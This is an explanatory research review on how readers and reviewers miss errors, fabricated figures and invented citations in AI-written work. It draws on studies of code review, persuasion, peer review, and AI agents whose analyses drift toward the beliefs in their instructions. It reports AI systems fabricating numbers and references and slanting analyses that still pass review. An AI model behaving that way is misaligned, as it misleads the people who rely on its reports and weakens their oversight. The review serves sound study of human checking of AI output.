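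Blanchard and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed compared different kinds of content, so it was unclear whether readers look harder at material they consider error-prone, such as numerical claims. The Boston results hint that numbers may get less scrutiny than summaries, at least when they are answers to mathematics problems. Readers may be right to trust an AI system's calculations, but they could easily extend that trust to the numbers it calculates from.

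Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school seniors a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce that rate.

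### Checks that could not have found the error

Many people say they do not check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an international survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted such output without checking it. Both figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI output.

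However, getting people to check would not be enough if their checks could not reveal the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did when they reviewed an AI agent's work. The errors were in computer code, and all 36 participants knew some Python, a programming language, so they were not lay reviewers like those who would read the clinic memo. The study is useful because it shows at which step each review went wrong.

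Each participant completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a visible failure, which automatic checks caught and a comment explained. In the last two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Before handing in the work, they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

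One silent defect would have produced wrong figures. The agent had to calculate a customer's running total from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

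Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%.

| How far the review got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required automatic checks | 65 |
| A check addressed a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26, plus 2 found without a targeted check |

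Almost everyone did some checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect on screen but did not realize what it meant.

For the clinic memo, recalculating the $100,440 and asking the AI system whether it is sure are both generic checks. Counting last year's missed appointments would be a targeted check, but the office manager would first have to suspect the 18% figure.

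Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying what they had missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. These ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since someone who always claims to be thorough may not be more careful than anyone else.

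Some defects were much easier to find than others. Participants resolved 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% of those in another task, a difference the researchers had not anticipated when they piloted the tasks. The main results do not include how often participants changed correct code, so the 39% cannot be compared with a false-alarm rate.

Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between them. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If the pattern is real, it is discouraging for reviewers of long reports, where several pages of sound numbers may separate an obvious error from the next one.

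### Time limits

Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they found the silent defects and 5.8 minutes when they missed them. Part of the difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. An experiment that assigns people different amounts of time avoids this problem.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments, including one of this kind, on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Participants could choose whether to consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with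 a short explanation.

These wrong answers are unsupported numbers because they don't follow from the facts in the puzzle. Unlike with an invented no-show rate, the reader has everything needed to expose them on the screen. But Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find attractive, and an arbitrary figure in a memo may not be.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory. Those without the assistant solved 45.8% of them. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The second figure is 14 points below the unaided score, which shows that wrong answers led people to miss puzzles they would otherwise have solved. Although half the assistant's answers were wrong, people with access to it were more confident in their performance (77%) than those without it (65%).

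Among people who had consulted the assistant, the share of right answers they rejected is roughly a false-alarm rate, and the share of wrong answers they rejected is roughly a hit rate.

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
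| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

The d' values are low in every condition without a bonus and feedback. People who had consulted the assistant were only slightly more likely to reject its answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The values are approximate because they pool people with different thresholds, and because someone can reject an answer without knowing what is wrong with it.

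In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy on the puzzles people did alone from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among those who used the assistant regularly, the limit reduced accuracy when the assistant was wrong from 20.4% to 12.1%. People followed wrong advice about as often without the limit (74.6%) as with it (72.3%). The negative d' in the table is not good evidence that hurried people preferred wrong answers, because the difference between the conditions could have been due to chance and some people may have run out of time before entering a right answer.

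A lack of time therefore makes people worse at detecting errors, but it is only part of the explanation. With no time limit, people still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers they consulted. Wen and colleagues' evaluators used their full three minutes and still approved many wrong answers. The people comparing SUVs could have spent longer but chose not to.

### Payment and feedback

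In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% among people with no bonus or feedback, and they also rejected fewer right answers. The bonus and feedback together clearly improved discernment, and did so more than any of the warnings, but this group still adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

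The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same participants received both, so it does not show whether paying for accuracy would improve reviews on its own. Money gives people a reason to think harder, while from feedback they learn that the assistant is sometimes wrong and that they have been missing its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, with no mention of a bonus for accuracy, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognized the defect more often. Practice could account for some of that improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

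Readers of AI-written reports seldom get feedback of this kind. If the clinic buys the reminder service and saves $50,000 instead of $100,440, the manager may find out a year later but still will not know which figure was wrong.

### Knowledge, ability and trust

Knowing the subject helps reviewers catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the six beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. The groups were small and participants rated their own skill, but the trend is what one would expect. Confidence did not fall with skill in the same way, so the least skilled reviewers gave little warning that their approval was less reliable.

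Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but did not measure numeracy, the ability to work with numbers. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher had about three-quarters lower odds of following a wrong answer. In the second, the score did not predict how often people followed the assistant's advice overall. Numeracy might help a reviewer notice that 25 whole-number ratings cannot average 3.47, but it would help less with the $150 per missed visit, because that number is possible.

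Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. People who trusted it more consulted the assistant more often in both experiments and were more likely to adopt what it told them. However, programmers who regularly delegated work to AI agents were no better at finding the silent defects than those who rarely did.

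## What makes an unsupported number believable

The office manager reading the clinic memo can't tell from the page whether reminders really reduce missed visits by 31%. Anyone who doesn't look up the study has to judge the figure by how it is presented. It is exact, it is part of a calculation with other figures, and it comes without hedging. Psychologists call features like these cues when people rely on them in place of direct evidence. Research supports some cues much better than others, and almost all of it concerns how much people believe or admire a text, rather than whether they find its errors.

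### 31% or "about a third"

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested how people respond to precise numbers in two experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the first, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and judged someone who gave a distance as 20.85 miles to be more confident than someone who said 21 miles. The second was a price-guessing game with 163 paid participants, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Participants preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 to those who suggested figures like $60.

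*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that readers may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted. In two experiments in *Context, precision, and social perception*, people formed different impressions of a speaker who said "forty-nine minutes" and one who said "about fifty minutes", and the setting changed those impressions. Business memos are a setting where readers expect exact figures.

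Trusting precise numbers is partly reasonable, because people tend to round when they are unsure. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) had 40 people read facts containing four-digit numbers and then recall 20 of the numbers. None of the true answers ended in zero, but participants rounded about half of theirs. Their more precise answers tended to be more accurate, although the average correlation was only 0.22.

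Seven participants never rounded, and their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these participants typed meaningless final digits when they didn't remember the real ones. Seven people are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how precision can mislead, since it is evidence of accuracy only if the writer would have been vaguer when less certain.

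Human writers also tend to avoid exact numbers when they want to mislead. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, told participants the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had them describe it to a recipient with either a number, such as "66 percent", or a word, such as "probable". When participants' pay depended on the recipient guessing accurately, they preferred words 14% of the time. When it depended on pushing the guess up or down, that share rose by 25 percentage points. Among academic researchers describing study results to government policymakers, the rise was 29 points.

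Thaler and colleagues conclude that vague words let people slant a message without feeling that they have lied. Most senders in their study didn't misreport numbers, so a reader has some reason to treat a colleague's exact figure as a sign of honesty. But numbers are not always more persuasive. Recipients were not especially suspicious of words, which moved their guesses further from the truth than numbers did.

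A language model's exact figure gives the reader no such assurance, because the model can produce "31%" as easily as "about a third".

### A meaningless equation

Meaningless formulas can impress readers. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) used Amazon Mechanical Turk to recruit 200 US adults who reported having a master's or doctorate and experience reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing in a foraging community and one on the job prospects of people with criminal records. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

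Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence to it. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the equation's symbols could represent.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
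|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It came mainly from readers outside mathematics, science and technology, though the medical group was too small to classify with any confidence. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. A manager who has read many reports without learning any statistics may therefore be no harder to impress than one who has read fewer.

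Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical skills give an equation too much credit because they cannot evaluate it, but did not test this explanation. It fits an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to nonexperts but not to neuroscientists. But Eriksson never asked participants whether the equation made sense, so some may have noticed that it was odd and assumed that the full paper explained it.

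The multiplication in the clinic memo is different, because the office manager can follow it. After checking it, the manager may feel that the whole memo has been checked. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) found that people are tempted to calculate when a problem contains numbers, even if the right answer requires no mathematics. They measured correct answers as well as impressions across three studies with 3,193 participants, and increasing a problem's numerical demands led to fewer correct answers. The participants were solving problems, not reviewing reports, but a reader who starts multiplying could easily miss a fault that arithmetic wouldn't reveal.

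### The trouble with the chart experiments

The best-known evidence that charts make claims believable is weak. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported that 67% of participants believed a claim about a new drug when they read it as text, and 97% when a simple graph of the same claim was added (Dawn, 2014). WGBH's *Just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014) describes two smaller experiments by the same team. In one, 56 people saw either a graph or an extra sentence repeating the information, and those shown the graph rated the drug as more effective. In the other, with 57 people, those shown a drug's chemical formula expected it to work two hours longer.

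Cornell later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques. By October 2018, journals had retracted 13 of his articles (Munafò, Hollands and Marteau, 2018, *Open science prevents mindless science*). The paper on graphs had not been retracted when Discover published *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). Tal told the magazine that he, not Wansink, had designed, run and analyzed the study, and that another researcher had reanalyzed one of its datasets and found the same results.

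Reanalyzing the same data cannot show whether the effect appears in new participants. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) reports four replications with a total of 623 people. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The charts seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only slightly. There is little reason to believe that a simple chart makes readers credulous, though an elaborate one in a long report might have other effects.

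### More claims, fewer of them true

There is much stronger evidence that the amount of detail matters, and it comes from AI-written text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues in writing with one of 19 models. The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, and participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after the conversation.

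The most effective strategy was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim corresponded to another 0.30 points of persuasion.

The same strategy made some of the models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it raised the number of checkable claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, while the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Participants therefore read roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about two.

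Being false did not appear to make a claim more persuasive. Telling another model to use fabricated information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all experimental conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of demanding more facts.

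In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against crowd workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the systems made about 12 claims and were only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

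Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These correlations don't prove that claims caused the persuasion, and limiting the AI also changed its speed and the length of its messages. But the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

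Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims without making them significantly more persuasive. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the increase was just 1.6 claims per conversation. If each extra claim added the 0.30 points found in the 2025 experiments, the coached debaters would have gained about half a point, which this comparison was too imprecise to detect.

A confident tone did not explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce their lead. Earlier work had linked one type of emphatic language to an AI's persuasiveness, so tone may matter in other settings. An exact number can also make an answer sound confident without emphatic words, as in the geography answers.

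These findings may apply less strongly to memos. The researchers counted all factual claims, not just numbers, and participants were discussing politics rather than reviewing an analysis. Participants could also reply, whereas a memo is more like a single written message. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

### Numbers as a sign of a human author

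Some readers treat numbers as evidence that a person wrote the text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 people with some background in machine learning or related fields, most of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate. The abstracts were written by humans, written by the small 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, or written by humans and edited by the model. The participants who had to guess which was which were right for 35 of 98 abstracts, about the same as chance.

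In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, one participant wrote that "the inclusion of numbers" made an abstract seem less likely to be the work of an AI, and was right in that case. Another considered an abstract untrustworthy because it contained no numbers. Readers also often criticized the human-written abstracts for giving too few quantitative details. The researchers did not vary the numbers experimentally, so these comments show that some trained readers use numbers as a cue, but not how many do or how much it affects them. The presence of numbers is also a poor test of authorship, since anyone can ask a model to include more.

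### Do the cues reduce detection?

Exact figures might make readers less willing to flag any number, which would lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate and could leave d' unchanged. Readers would get worse at telling supported numbers from unsupported ones if the unsupported ones tended to look more exact. For example, if an honest author writes "roughly a quarter to a third, depending on the clinic" and an invented figure beside it is 31%, a reader who prefers precision would doubt the better-supported statement. Including many figures could also leave reviewers too little time to check each one. A reviewer with ten minutes has a minute for each of 10 figures, but only 15 seconds for each of 40.

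Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments had little sense of which partners were unreliable. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. These results do not show that the volume of claims prevented participants from noticing, because they might have missed the same falsehoods in a shorter conversation.

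The experiments on precise advisers, equations and charts measured belief, preference or perceived quality, not whether readers caught wrong figures. Their results only make it plausible that these cues make wrong figures harder to detect. Researchers could test precision directly by writing a wrong figure as "31%" in some copies of a memo and "about a third" in others, then counting how often readers flag the wrong figure and the correct ones in each version.

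### How exact could the 31% be?

In the clinic memo, rounding the 31% to "about a third" would only raise the estimated saving from $100,440 to $108,000. The extra precision hardly affects the decision, but it makes the figure look like a measurement.

A real study would rarely justify that much precision. Suppose a trial followed 1,000 patients with one appointment each and sent reminders to half of them. If 90 patients missed their appointments without reminders and 62 missed them with reminders, reminders reduced missed visits by 31%. But the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 7% to 49%. With the memo's other inputs, that interval would correspond to a saving of about $23,000 to $158,000.

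Many people who had read such a trial would honestly write "31%" and leave out the confidence interval, so a missing interval doesn't show that the figure is fabricated. The office manager could ask the AI system for the interval and the number of patients, but a model that invented the 31% could invent those too, and the extra detail might make the figure more convincing.

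## How many errors expert peer reviewers find

The office manager could send the clinic memo to a researcher who studies missed appointments. Scientific journals do something similar in peer review, where an editor asks a few researchers in the field to look for faults in a manuscript and recommend whether to publish it. Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. People wrote these manuscripts long before chatbots existed, but the task resembles checking an AI-written analysis because the reviewers had a whole document in front of them and nobody told them where the faults were.

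### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine treatment, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript, and sent it to the reviewers of Annals of Emergency Medicine. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers, and 221 returned a report.

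The largest trial took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 of the journal's reviewers. They disguised three published reports of trials about organizing clinical work and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers received the papers months apart and knew they were part of a study. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported which errors the reviewers found.

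| Trial | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58 major errors |
| Second paper | | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.71 major errors |
| Third paper | | 9 major, 5 minor | 3.0 major errors |

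The experts therefore found between 25% and 34% of the serious errors. Lay participants in Nahar's experiment who were not warned detected 25% of subtle fabrications, but the two rates are not very comparable because those participants rated short statements one at a time, while the peer reviewers had to search an entire paper for flaws in its methods. A lay reader could not have recognized most of those flaws.

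BMJ reviewers noticed biased randomization more often than any other error. In a randomized trial, chance should decide which patients get the treatment, because otherwise the groups may differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors in a study's context, which reviewers were likely to miss.

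These counts may understate how many errors reviewers could have found, because some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But that cannot explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection missed errors, and they found fewer than the others. The experimenters also counted only the errors that reviewers correctly identified, so the published results do not show how many of the reviewers' other criticisms were wrong.

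### Training reviewers and hiding authors' names

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a day of face-to-face training, another a self-teaching package, and a third no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 of the nine major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after that, the trained groups averaged 3.18 and 3.37 and the untrained group 2.71. This smaller difference was not statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and for multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed largely because the untrained reviewers did better on the third paper than on the second.

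Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of those who used the package and 84% of those who attended the training day did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer, since every paper was badly flawed. But without a sound paper for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much the training improved reviewers' judgment and how much it just made them more critical.

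Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review of 10 randomized trials, rates the evidence that training improves error detection as low-certainty. Its figures come from one study of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These are almost certainly the results for the BMJ's third paper, so the review doesn't independently confirm them.

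Hiding the authors' identities did not help reviewers find errors either. Godlee and colleagues varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. The groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, with no significant differences between them. Reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection. This suggests that knowing affected how reviewers judged the faults they saw, or how lenient they were, more than how many they saw.

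Two other trials hid authors' names from reviewers and measured the quality of the reviews instead of the errors found. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans detected no difference large enough to matter to editors. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), a trial of 127 manuscripts, reviews written without the names received slightly higher ratings, 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

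### Impossible figures in plain sight

Most of the planted errors were flaws in method. The closest evidence on numerical errors comes from Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*. They asked 260 people in seven countries to check the tables and figures of one published report for discrepancies, meaning results that could not all be true. The report, on a stem cell treatment for heart failure, contained at least 39 discrepancies, none of them planted for the experiment.

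Simple arithmetic was enough to find some of the errors. The report gave 18.1% as the share of 200 patients with a particular lesion, but 36 patients would be 18.0% and 37 would be 18.5%. A measure of oxygen uptake fell by 7, from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3. Elsewhere, patients who had died or dropped out were recorded as attending later examinations.

Readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies. Most of them (62%) found none, although one found 26. The most noticeable discrepancy was a difference between the treated and untreated groups at the start of the study, which 82% of readers missed. None of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure severity scale that has no negative values.

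Half of the participants were medical students, so this is not a pure test of expertise, but the typical participant among the others also found nothing. Even those who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task, about 20 minutes, found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Taking longer and having published more papers were each weakly associated with finding more discrepancies.

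The participants' later accounts offer a better explanation. They had been told to look for discrepancies, but only 30% described doing so in both main tables. Many had looked for the study's conclusions or compared the two groups of patients. They were reading to learn whether the treatment worked, as a manager reads the clinic memo to learn whether reminders save money. A specialist reading the memo that way could easily miss the impossible mean of 3.47, because noticing it requires a calculation unrelated to appointments.

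The 4.7% comes from a single report that the researchers chose because it was full of problems, so it is not a general detection rate for impossible numbers. A discrepancy also doesn't prove fabrication. Cole and colleagues point out that a percentage may look impossible because some patients' data were missing and the authors forgot to report the smaller total.

### Errors that the page cannot reveal

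A reader who had only the paper could see all of these faults, but even an expert cannot detect some others that way. The stem cell report described an observational study of 391 patients. In a second publication, numerically identical data appeared as the results of a blinded randomized trial of 578 patients. Someone with only one of the two papers could not have discovered this. Investigators find some invented results only when they examine the raw patient data.

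The misattributed 18% in the clinic memo is hidden in the same way. A specialist might know that 18% is a common rate for missed appointments, which would make the figure seem more plausible even though it is wrong for this clinic. The planted-error trials therefore test experts on the type of error they are best able to find.

### Fabricated references that passed review

Reviewers don't need a paper's data to check whether its references exist. In January 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero published a list of 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues compiled the list (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*) by scanning 4,841 papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% in either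 case.

GPTZero sells the tool that found the citations, and the announcement promotes it. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that another conference, ICLR, has hired the company to check submissions for fabricated references. GPTZero's own staff confirmed each case, but the company printed the references in full so that others could look them up. Some cases are hard to dispute. One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another named John Smith and Jane Doe. One paper contained 13 of the 100 fabricated citations.

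An academic team with a free, open-source checker found a problem of similar size. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and confirmed invalid references in 604 of them, or 1.07%. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.61% in 2025. People also produce bad references, which the earlier rate reflects. The count includes real works with badly garbled titles. One such title appeared in 16 papers, probably because authors copied it from the same faulty source.

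The NeurIPS board told Fortune, which published Goldman's article, that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a chatbot a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This is a fair defense of a paper whose results come from its own experiments, but not of the clinic memo, where the nonexistent study is the only basis for the 31% and therefore for the estimated saving.

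The board also said that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Reviewers may have caught many fabricated references in papers that the conference then rejected, but GPTZero's count would not include them because it scanned only accepted papers. The count shows that some fabrications got through review, but not what share reviewers caught.

Reviewers for ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, identified "many non-existent references", and the organizers rejected the submissions containing them, according to the *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*. An automated check of the final versions, with human experts confirming every flag, then found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. The organizers initially rejected these papers, and an update to the statement directs them to the normal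 resubmission process. ACL did not publish the number that reviewers caught, so the share they missed cannot be calculated.

### Why reviewers miss them

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 citations by type. Sixty-six were wholly invented, and 27 mixed real and invented details. Four linked to a real paper that did not match the reference, so a reviewer who clicked the link might have thought the citation was genuine. The other three were two unfinished templates and a plausible title that belonged to no known work. Ansari, who sorted them alone, argues that reviewers missed the citations because each combined several features that made it look genuine.

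That may be true of the better imitations, but "Firstname Lastname" is an obvious placeholder. A simpler explanation is that few reviewers had read the reference lists closely. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 30 respondents answered questions about their work as reviewers.

| Does the reviewer check the references? | Respondents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Yes, carefully | 7 |
| Yes, by skimming | 18 |
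| No | 5 |

Of the 30 respondents, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references, and only two frequently clicked on a link to confirm that a cited paper existed. When they did look at the references, it was most often to see whether important work was missing. The sample is small, and the true share of careful checkers could be lower because respondents may exaggerate their diligence.

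In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether reviewers check that a cited work supports the claim attached to it. They interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. Lack of time was the most common obstacle, reported by 88% of those surveyed. Of the same group, 63% had trouble finding the relevant passage in the source, 43% mentioned unfamiliarity with the subject, and 40% could not always get access to the cited paper.

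Checking references takes considerable time. The average paper at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, cited about 15 works in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. Looking up 80 references at two minutes each would take two hours and 40 minutes, and would show only whether the works exist. Xu's team needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand.

Reviewers also disagree about whose job it is to check citations. One interviewee regarded checking the literature as "primarily the author's responsibility". Another checked references mainly to learn about the research. Of the 188 survey respondents who consulted their conference's guidelines, half had never seen them mention checking citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions.

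Interviewees therefore chose which citations to check. They looked more closely at those supporting a paper's central comparisons or its claim to fill a gap in research, and tended to skip background references that seemed reasonable. This strategy would be sensible for the clinic memo, since it would lead straight to the study behind the 31%. But the reviewer has to recognize which claims matter and which seem reasonable. Several interviewees said they struggled to do this outside their own field, and one avoided making strong criticisms there. An expert reviewing outside their field may be in nearly the same position as a lay reviewer, even though their title makes their approval look more reassuring.

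### Sound numbers, opposite conclusions

Even a reviewer who checked every number and reference could approve a misleading analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 real datasets and four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Half of the agents received instructions describing one belief about the answer, and the other half received instructions describing an opposing belief. The researchers told all the agents to analyze the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to reach a particular result.

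Each agent tried 100 statistical models over 10 rounds and chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which result to report. For example, agents on both sides found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. An agent with an anti-immigration belief treated this as evidence of an effect, while one with a pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

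The two sides estimated how much a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population changes support for welfare, and their estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Among human research teams that had analyzed the same data, the gap between those for and against immigration was 2.8 points. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

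Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They read a structured summary of the choices behind each result, with roughly the detail a published paper would give, and looked for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. They did not know that AI agents had done the work or what instructions the agents had. For 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), at least two of the three reviewers passed the work, and these 31 included analyses from both sides of every question. An AI reviewer judged all 160 analyses and passed 137.

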